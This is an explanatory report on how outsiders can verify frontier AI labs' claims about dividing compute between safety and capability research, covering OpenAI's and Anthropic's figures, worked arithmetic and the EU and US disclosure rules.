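# Checking from outside how frontier AI labs divide compute between safety and capabilities

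## What a lab's compute is used for, and who wants to check

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Compute is the computing work done on specialised AI chips, and its basic unit is the chip-hour, one chip running for one hour. People in the industry also use the word for the equipment. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes it as the chips, data centres and power a lab needs to train models and run them for customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both given figures for the part of their compute that goes to making models safer. To confirm such a figure, an outsider has to know what the rest of the compute is used for.

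Which companies count as frontier labs is partly a matter of judgment. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five that Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, believes had the most capacity in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Leading Chinese labs have less hardware, but Epoch also counts them as frontier developers if their models compete globally. OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies that mostly rent their chips from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so those cloud companies have reason to know how many chips the labs rent. The other three labs are part of larger firms. Google's chips also support its ordinary business and serve outside renters, including Anthropic, so somebody has to decide how much of Google's compute to count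 as DeepMind's.

### Counting different chips in one unit

Labs run mixed fleets. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and an hour on one of these is worth more or less than an hour on another. Analysts get around this by converting everything into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100. They take the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak (8-bit arithmetic is a coarse, fast kind that suits AI), divide it by the H100's figure, and multiply by the number of chips:

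H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of the H100)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second and Amazon's Trainium2 a peak of 1,299 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3. A lab with 100,000 Trainium2s and 100,000 TPUv7s would have roughly 296,000 H100-equivalents, and running them all for a day would use about 7.1 million H100-equivalent hours. Real fleets are larger. Epoch's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. One percentage point of a fleet that size is about 17,000 H100s running around the clock, so a difference of a few points in the share used for safety matters.

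The unit has weaknesses that affect shares as well as totals. It counts a chip's peak arithmetic, but in practice a chip achieves only part of that peak. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection that accompanies a scenario of very fast AI progress, assumes 40 percent. Peak arithmetic is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 18 November 2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. That suggests that newer hardware runs agents better than the conversion implies. If a lab gave its safety teams older chips and kept the newest for everyone else, the two groups could log the same number of H100-equivalent hours and get quite different amounts of work done.

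### The kinds of use

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips at once. Researchers also run smaller experiments to test ideas before committing to them. For example, they might train several small models that differ in one respect and compare the results.

Inference means running a trained model to get an output, such as an answer, a program or a plan. Running a model for paying businesses or the public is called serving customers, or external inference. Internal inference is the lab's own use of models, which includes coding by staff with the lab's model, testing before release, generating artificial training data, and running research agents.

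*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI system into a development phase, in which a lab designs, trains and enhances a model, and a deployment phase, in which many copies of it run. Internal inference has blurred this division, because a model that helps build its successor is in both phases at once. For checking a lab's claims, it makes sense to count such work as R&D compute, along with training and experiments, and to count the compute used for serving customers separately.

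R&D compute divides again by aim. Capability research aims to make models more capable or cheaper to run. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Plenty of work serves both aims.

Anthropic's spending gives an idea of how one lab divides its compute. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document a company must submit in the United States before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyses the figures. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27 percent of that, $2.38 billion, went to serving paying customers. Free access to Claude took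 up to $640 million more by the magazine's estimate, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, for training, research and internal use. Chip-hours may divide somewhat differently from dollars. Anthropic's compute spending has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. The same chip can process customer requests in the afternoon and run an experiment at night, so there may be no safety cluster for an inspector to visit.

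Serving customers is also hard to separate from research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI progress, points out that a lab could have an outside company use the lab's model as a customer to generate training data and send it back. The lab could also train on its logs of customer conversations. In either case, the chip-hours used to generate the data would count as external inference, even though the data benefited research.

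### Why AI labor is a compute question

Research used to be done by people, who are listed on a payroll. Labs now give part of the work to AI agents, which are models that write code, start experiments and read the results over many steps with little supervision. Agents run on chips, so every hour of their work uses inference compute. If a lab has 10,000 agents at work and moves 1,000 of them from interpretability to making training more efficient, it moves compute from safety research to capability research. The lab still has the same chips, the same people on each team and the same total internal inference.

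Running the agents probably takes less compute than the work they direct. AI 2027 projects that the leading company will use 5 to 10 percent of its compute for running AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments, and 20 percent for generating training data. A real lab's numbers could be very different. But if these proportions are roughly right, agents direct several times as much compute as they consume, and an outsider who counted only the inference that runs them would miss most of what they use.

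AI labor is also likely to grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes Anthropic's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or having AI systems build better AI systems. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not do this.

### Size, kind and purpose

A workload is any job a lab runs on its chips. An outsider may want to know its size, the kind of computation (such as training, or inference for a customer), and its purpose. Size can be measured in chip-hours, so a job that runs on 2,000 H100s for three days uses 144,000. Suppose that job is reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model gets rewards for good outputs. The lab may be rewarding the model for refusing to help with weapons or for writing better software, and the two jobs could look nearly identical from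 outside.

A lab's total compute is easier to establish than its division between training and inference, and the purpose of the compute is the hardest to establish. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the first two among the things that outsiders could verify now or fairly soon. Purpose has to be inferred from what the researchers were trying to do.

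### Who is looking from outside

The general public sees the least. It has company blog posts, press reports and the work of groups such as Epoch AI, which use disclosures about electricity and spending to estimate how many chips a lab has. These sources give only a rough idea of a lab's total compute, and Epoch warns that its figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. Most of what the public knows about how a lab divides that total comes from the lab's own announcements.

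Private investors sometimes receive documents that everyone else sees only if they leak. Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, for example, relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Some of this information becomes public when a lab sells shares on the stock market. As Hindustan Times noted, Anthropic would be the first standalone frontier lab to list, and OpenAI has put off its listing until next year. A prospectus sorts spending by accounting category, so inference for paying customers falls under cost of revenue, and nearly everything else that runs on chips falls under research and development. Alignment work and the next big training run therefore appear on the same line. The cover also carries a standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, has not passed judgment on the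 document's accuracy.

Regulators can demand information, within the powers the law gives them. Several governments already require developers to report on their own systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. A regulator that only receives reports may know little more than an investor does about whether the lab's categories are right.

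A contracted auditor is a firm that checks a particular claim under an agreement with the lab or a government. It might see billing records, job logs and internal budgets, but only those the agreement covers. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within the lab with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluator could in principle trace a job from the log to the code to the person who started it. Some proposals combine these roles. The AI Futures Project wants auditors with the access of privileged employees to check that compute reported as customer service really is customer service. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing commits the company to embedded evaluators, but not to slowing its research unless the rest of the industry slows down too.

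### Why they ask

Some of the interest comes from labs' own public statements. OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by 2023 to research on aligning superintelligent AI, and Anthropic has reported that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Customers, employees and journalists want to know whether such numbers are true.

Knowing how labs divide their compute matters more if a government requires a particular split. The AI Futures Project proposes, as one option, that US labs spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It suggests starting the safety minimum at around 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if a lab spent all of it on capabilities. Others have called for safety funding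 without specifying compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

The proposals stem from worry about the pace of AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Limiting compute is an obvious way to control the pace, because once AI agents do the research, its speed depends heavily on how many chips they get. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the pace of capability progress as φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive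 research becomes with a model of capability F. The exponent ε measures how strongly pace responds to compute, and Gan sets it at one half. Halving x then cuts the pace, at any given capability and date, to about 71 percent of what it would have been. A period of rapid progress that would have taken 18 months takes only about 22, because the lab's compute keeps growing.

In the same model, extra safety compute taken from customers and spent mostly early lowers the probability of a permanent loss of human control from 75 percent to 51 percent. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says the results are conditional on such judgments and are not estimates of the actual risk. A reader who finds 75 percent far too high can still accept that the division of compute changes both the speed of progress and how much safety knowledge a lab has when each new capability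 arrives. The model also assumes that the regulator can observe every use of compute and that the lab carries out whatever allocation the regulator sets, which is an advantage real regulators lack.

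## Stating a safety share so that it can be checked

The regulator in Gan's model can see every use of compute, but even it could not confirm a statement such as "we spend 10 percent of our compute on safety", because it is unclear what the 10 percent is a percentage of. The numerator of a safety share is the compute used for safety work, and the denominator is some larger total over the same period. The lab also needs a rule for work that advances both safety and capabilities. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its users did not want and also makes it a better product. A lab can change the percentage by changing the numerator, the denominator, the period or the rule, without changing how it uses its compute.

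### One month at an invented lab

A hypothetical lab has 1 million H100-equivalents, which provide 720 million H100-equivalent hours over 30 days (1,000,000 × 24 × 30). Serving customers uses 30 percent of those hours, and safeguard classifiers, which screen for misuse, use 5 percent. Another 5 percent are idle because chips are broken, held in reserve or newly delivered. The remaining 60 percent, or 432 million hours, is R&D compute. Within R&D, capability research uses 80 percent (345.6 million hours), mixed work 14 percent (60.5 million) and safety research 6 percent (25.9 million).

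The main categories, though not the numbers, follow Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for how labs should disclose their compute. The lab's safety share depends on what it puts above and below the line:

| What the lab counts as safety | Share of all compute (720 million hours) | Share of compute in use (684 million) | Share of R&D compute (432 million) |
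|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research only | 3.6% | 3.8% | 6% |
| Safety research and half of the mixed work | 7.8% | 8.2% | 13% |
| Safety research and all of the mixed work | 12% | 12.6% | 20% |

The lab could announce 3.6 percent or 20 percent without falsifying a log, and an auditor who had confirmed every chip-hour would have to accept either number.

Counting safeguard classifiers can raise the figure further. A lab has a fair argument for counting them as safety because they exist to prevent harm, but they run alongside customer traffic and so fall outside R&D. Adding their 36 million hours to both the numerator and the denominator raises the share from 20 to 26 percent. Adding them only to the numerator gives 28 percent, which is not a true share because the numerator includes hours that the denominator leaves out. Counting classifiers also ties the safety share to sales, because they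 have more to screen when customers send more requests. The share can therefore rise in a year when the lab does no additional safety research.

The period also matters, because a lab that looked at its logs before choosing a sample week could report twice its monthly average. The invented lab uses 14.4 million hours of compute a day on R&D, and its safety teams use 25.9 million hours over the month. Suppose the safety teams use 12 million of those hours in the week before a model release. Safety research then takes about 12 percent of R&D compute that week, about 4 percent over the other 23 days, and 6 percent over the whole month.

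### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of a pledge about compute. Under the headline, OpenAI dedicates 20 percent of the compute it has secured to date "to this effort". In the body, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. Only the second version includes a time period, and neither includes a schedule.

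"Secured to date" suggests a fixed base, which is whatever OpenAI had in July 2023. That might mean the chips it was running or might also include chips it had contracted for and not yet received. Either way it is an amount of equipment, and a promise to use equipment has to specify for how long. OpenAI could have meant a fifth of one year's work by the 2023 fleet, in instalments of 5 percent a year. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 fleet, running on alignment for all four years. A reader who overlooked "to date" might expect a fifth of everything OpenAI would own or rent in each year. If the fleet doubles every year, the first reading gives safety a share of 5% ÷ 2^(n−1) in year n. The three readings compare as follows:

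| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total, in years of work by the whole 2023 fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 fleet each year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet throughout | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| 20% of the current fleet each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.0 |

The most generous reading requires fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest. The assumption that the fleet doubles each year may be cautious. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. Spending and chip numbers may grow at different rates, but if the fleet had tripled each year, the narrowest reading would end at 0.2 percent of OpenAI's compute.

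Journalists immediately reported the wording differently. The Decoder wrote of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", which keeps the base fixed. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 percent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to make the four years the period in which OpenAI gets the chips. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which includes neither the base nor the period.

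It is also unclear which work counts toward the numerator. The version of the commitment under the announcement's headline suggests that the compute is for the new team. In the body, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute, and it describes work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. By that wording, safety tests of a product about to go on sale would not count toward the 20 percent. In 2024, however, OpenAI described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety efforts across the whole company over a "multi-year period". Those tests probably would count under this description, which also drops the original deadline.

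About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the compute. Whether that would break the pledge depends partly on whose compute the pledge covered and partly on timing. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI could have met the pledge in full by giving alignment no compute for three years and then a fifth of the 2023 fleet for one year, which would be 2.5 percent of the compute of year four. Until July 2027, then, an auditor with access to every log could report how much compute alignment had received but could not conclude that OpenAI had missed its target.

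### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic's figure, unlike OpenAI's, describes past compute use, and it has a stated denominator and dates. Anthropic published it on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes measures other labs could also publish. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* describes the method as a snapshot of how the company used all its compute between 13 and 20 July. Safety work received about 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D and about 12 percent of the compute for AI-led R&D. That work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

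The 12 percent is easy to misread because it is the safety share of only the research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-led work made up 12 percent of all R&D compute, which would measure automation, not safety. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". That changes the denominator from R&D compute to all compute and makes the numerator sound like safeguard classifiers. At the invented lab, 6 percent of R&D compute is 25.9 million hours a month, while 6 percent of all compute is 43.2 million. Anthropic calculated the headline figure from the same post, that Claude leads 26 percent of its R&D work, from a sample of tasks and not from chip-hours.

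With the right denominators, the two figures limit each other, and an outsider can use that. Call the AI-led part of R&D compute *a*, and let *s* be the safety share of the rest. Then

0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) = 0.06

The share of Anthropic's R&D compute used for AI-led work, *a*, cannot exceed one half, or slightly more allowing for rounding, because the safety share of the rest, *s*, cannot fall below zero. If *a* was a quarter, *s* was 4 percent. If Anthropic published a figure of 70 percent for *a* in the same week, one of its three numbers would have to be wrong, or the definitions would have to differ. A reader would also need to know whether compute for AI-led R&D means only the chips that run the agents or also the experiments the agents start.

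Safety work's share of Anthropic's total compute was lower than 6 percent. If R&D used about two thirds of the company's compute that week, the same as its share of compute spending in the first half of the year, safety work used about 4 percent of the total.

Anthropic also disclosed its rule for mixed work. Reuters' Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed as capability work the compute that advanced safety and capability equally, and for that reason called its figures conservative. The rule covers only evenly mixed work, so work that helps both but leans toward safety presumably still counts as safety. Dean and Larsen would go further and count anything with a positive effect on capabilities as capability work. Suppose the 14 percent of mixed work at the invented lab consists of 5 points that lean toward safety, 4 that are even and 5 that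 lean toward capability. Anthropic's rule then gives a safety share of 11 percent, and Dean and Larsen's gives 6. "Conservative" is a fair description if the alternative is to credit evenly mixed work to safety, but other rules would produce lower numbers.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to overcount capability work when a case is unclear. Their definition and Dean and Larsen's are meant for limiting capability research, however, and the work they exclude is not all safety work. Westover and Sheffield would count some narrow product development as non-capability work, for example. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure assigns 64 percent of all compute to capability R&D and 4 percent to "non-capabilities R&D". A lab that presented the 4 percent as its safety share could be including work on its app's design.

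Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caveat that no standard method exists for these measurements, so another lab's 6 percent might not measure the same thing. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinate to slow down. It plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor the measures. Until they do, the public has to trust that Anthropic sorted its work correctly and cannot tell whether the week in July was typical.

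### A checklist for a checkable claim

Dean and Larsen propose that a lab publish its compute allocation at regular intervals, for example every two weeks, which would remove the choice of a convenient week. Their proposal and the trouble with the two real claims suggest what a lab should specify:

- The kinds of work it counts as safety, with some borderline examples, and whether safeguard classifiers and tests of current products are among them.
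- The total it divides by, in hours as well as by name, and whether that total includes idle chips.
- The start and end of the period, and whether it chose the period in advance. ("13 to 20 July" is seven days or eight, depending on whether both Mondays count.)
- The rule for mixed work. If the hours of mixed work have a line of their own, readers who prefer a different rule can apply it.
- The ratios it uses to convert different chips into one unit, and whether it counts the hours it reserved for a team or the hours the team actually used.
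- For a promise, whether the base is fixed or grows with the fleet, and how much compute is due in each year.
- How it classified the work, who checked the classification, which discrepancies the checker could not resolve, and how large the error could be.

The invented lab could meet most of this in two sentences: "From 1 to 30 June, 25.9 million of the 432 million H100-equivalent hours we used for R&D went to alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability tests. Another 60.5 million went to mixed work, which we count as capability research." An auditor could check whether each sentence is true, and a reader could calculate the safety share as 6 percent without the mixed work or 20 percent with it. OpenAI could have made its pledge checkable by promising a number of chip-hours for each of the four years and naming the teams that would get them.

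Dean and Larsen would add short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random with each project's chance proportional to the compute it used. If one mislabelled project used a tenth of that compute, it would have a 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent, chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the label was wrong, and a lab would be harder to catch if it split the project into many small ones and described each innocently.

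### Inputs and results

A safety share measures an input, so a lab could satisfy the whole checklist without showing the public whether its models had become safer. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, and that the share therefore cannot represent its whole safety effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Some of that research depends more on expert staff than on chips, so a lab could hire fifty excellent interpretability researchers and its share might barely change.

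Capability results can also change without a matching change in inputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that AI was speeding up the research. METR limited the estimate to well-specified tasks, and its own team disagreed on some points. Training compute also excludes the compute used for experiments and for running agents. Still, if research can become that much more productive, a lab could speed up while keeping its capability share steady.

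A required minimum share would also give labs an incentive to waste compute. If the invented lab had to raise safety research from 6 to 10 percent of R&D compute, it could do so with real, correctly labelled chip-hours by running every evaluation several more times, or by using its largest model where a small one would do.

These are good reasons not to treat a safety share as a grade, but the share is still useful because chip-hours can be counted, while there is no agreed unit for how much safer a model has become. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). If a lab measures its share the same way every time, outsiders can see whether its priorities are changing. They also need the number of chip-hours, because a lab whose fleet doubles while its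 safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent is using a third more compute on safety than before.

Other measures can cover some of what the share misses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to help show, among other things, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. According to the paper, no single metric tracks this perfectly, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. Labs might share the most sensitive metrics only with governments or outside auditors.

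## Reading what laws and codes already make developers report

None of the main AI laws, codes and agreements in the European Union and the United States requires a lab to report how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Some require figures on training compute. The closest any of them comes to covering the split is an EU code under which labs describe the resources they give to the teams that test models for danger. A lab or a legislature could add the split to others, and a lab that gave a false figure could then face a fine.

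### Training compute in the EU

The EU AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep technical documentation on each model. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to include the computing resources used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Providers can record both on a standard form. According to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, the form covers compute for training only, but energy for both training and inference.

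The compute entry therefore describes one finished model, which may have taken only a small part of the lab's chip time. California's law starts to apply at a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 7.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of that size takes about 35 million H100 hours. The invented lab with a million H100-equivalents has 720 million H100 hours a month, so the form would cover about 5 percent of one month's compute. Frontier runs can be several times larger, but the form would still leave out small experiments, abandoned runs and research agents, and it would not show how much compute went to safety.

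The public does not see these entries. Under the *Model Documentation Form*, providers hand over the items meant for regulators only after the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, requests them and states the legal basis and purpose of its request. The AI Office can also ask on behalf of national authorities.

Chips draw power at a fairly predictable rate, so an authority that receives the form could check the compute figure against the energy figure, but only if the provider measured the two separately. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a provider who does not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on compute. The comparison would then check only the provider's arithmetic. The regulator adds that the detailed requirements do not exist yet because the technical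 standards are not yet available.

A study for the Commission may produce better data. The study's consultation covered energy use in development and everyday operation as well as training, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Figures for each stage would help an outsider separate research from running models for customers, but not safety research from other research.

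The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request.

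### Computational resources in the EU's safety code

Providers of the most capable models have further duties under the AI Act, which presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, has a Safety and Security chapter on how to meet these duties. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for lab staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, so it has to show compliance by other means and may get more requests for information.

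The chapter does mention compute for safety in Measure 8.2, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories commit to having their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risk (large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control). The measure lists people, money, access to information and knowledge, and "computational resources". The allocation must be appropriate for the risks.

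A lab could satisfy Measure 8.2 with very little compute, because the measure sets no amount or ratio and does not require the lab to report what it allocated. The measure also concerns people who manage risk, who need not be safety researchers. The Code expects labs to make some executives responsible for the risks their own departments create, and it gives the head of research as an example. If that person runs both the alignment team and the next big training run, all the department's compute has gone to someone responsible for managing risk. The AI Office would surely reject that reading, but the measure does not require the lab to record the two uses separately.

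The Code goes further on evaluations. Teams that test models must have "adequate compute budgets", which allow for long runs, several tests at once and repeats. The Model Report, a document on a model's risks, must also describe the access and other resources the lab gave its own evaluation teams and external evaluators. The AI Office normally gets this report without redactions by the time the model goes on the market, so it receives an account of one part of safety research.

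That account may contain no chip-hours, because a lab can describe a budget in words. Even an exact figure would leave out alignment and interpretability. If dangerous-capability tests use a fifth of the invented lab's 25.9 million hours of safety research, the report would cover 5.2 million hours, or 1.2 percent of R&D compute. The AI Office could not calculate that percentage, because the report would not include the total of 432 million hours.

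Model Reports also cover AI labor in general terms. Labs describe how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also outline how they plan to develop it over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. The AI Office should be able to tell from this that a model does research, but not how many agents work on capabilities and how many on safety.

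The AI Office can ask for more. Measure 10.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to tracking the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they follow the Code. A board paper on the evaluation team's compute budget would be an obvious example of such a record. However, signatories do not have to keep these records in one place and may compile them only when asked. The public gets summaries of Model Reports where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Labs may remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries, and would probably treat their compute budgets as such.

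Whether the AI Office asks labs for this information depends partly on how many staff it has. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter said in 2025 that the office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so a unit that size could assign several people to each lab.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have stricter duties. In the full text, available in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), a developer's compute matters only for the 10^26 threshold. A developer that accepts that the law covers it confirms that one of its models passed the threshold, but does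 not have to say by how much.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer judges whether a model is dangerous, protects model weights from theft, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. None of the topics is about compute or any other resource. The developer also publishes a report with each new model, on matters such as the model's intended uses and the results of risk assessments.

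A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, which can include using them as research agents. It sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California exempts them from its public records law, and the Office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. A lab could include how much compute its research agents use, but it does not have to, and the public would not see the figure.

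New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it is quite similar to California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report safety incidents. Its fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In an August 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that neither state's law requires disclosures specific to such research. The report also lists information that labs could usefully publish, including a breakdown of their actual compute use across tasks. IFP says US federal and state law impose only minimal duties to disclose this kind of information to the public.

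### Audits without a figure to check

SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits from 2028. Unlike a published framework, an audit lets someone from outside the lab see its records. But auditors check against a standard, so an audit is useful here only if its standard mentions compute. If a lab's framework never promised a minimum for alignment, an auditor who compared the lab's conduct with that framework could find no fault in a year when the lab devoted no compute to alignment.

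As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Rules like these could make it easier to trust an auditor's opinion on the share of compute a lab uses for safety, but neither bill would have required a lab to produce that figure.

Audits are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers: companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment with internal controls, an internal team checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and a board committee receives the reports and makes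 sure the company fixes any problems.

These audits examine a lab's controls, so a lab with excellent monitoring could pass with a tiny alignment budget. An auditor would have reason to look at compute only if the company treated a minimum allocation as one of its controls. The two-page accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they could add a common way of reporting compute without waiting for Congress.

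### Federal reporting, past and proposed

The federal government collected compute figures for a time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told companies to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report any computing cluster above 10^20 operations a second (about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit peak), with its location and total computing power. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

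The cluster reports would have helped with the denominator of a safety share by giving the government an official figure for the capacity of large clusters, but they did not cover what the chips were used for. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes a fuller list of things companies could disclose before a big training run, including the expected compute, the dates, the size of the cluster, and the resources available to the people who will test the model. With all of these, a government could compare the resources for testing a model with those for training it. It could also check the figures against one another, because a cluster's size limits how much computation it can do between two dates. Belfield accepts that companies may consider much of this commercially sensitive, and suggests that some of it go only to trusted recipients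 such as their home governments.

More recent federal review is voluntary. In August 2026 the White House and the leading AI companies agreed on a framework that lets the government review frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the rules were not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a review covers compute.

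Members of Congress have introduced two bills that would require reporting on models in internal use. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, as IFP describes it, would require a public framework, confidential summaries of internal-use risk for the Commerce Department, and incident reports within 72 hours. This is close to a federal version of SB 53. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 would require reports on internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can substantially speed up or automate AI research. Such a report might alert the government that AI labor had become important at a lab. Neither bill would require a breakdown of compute, according to IFP.

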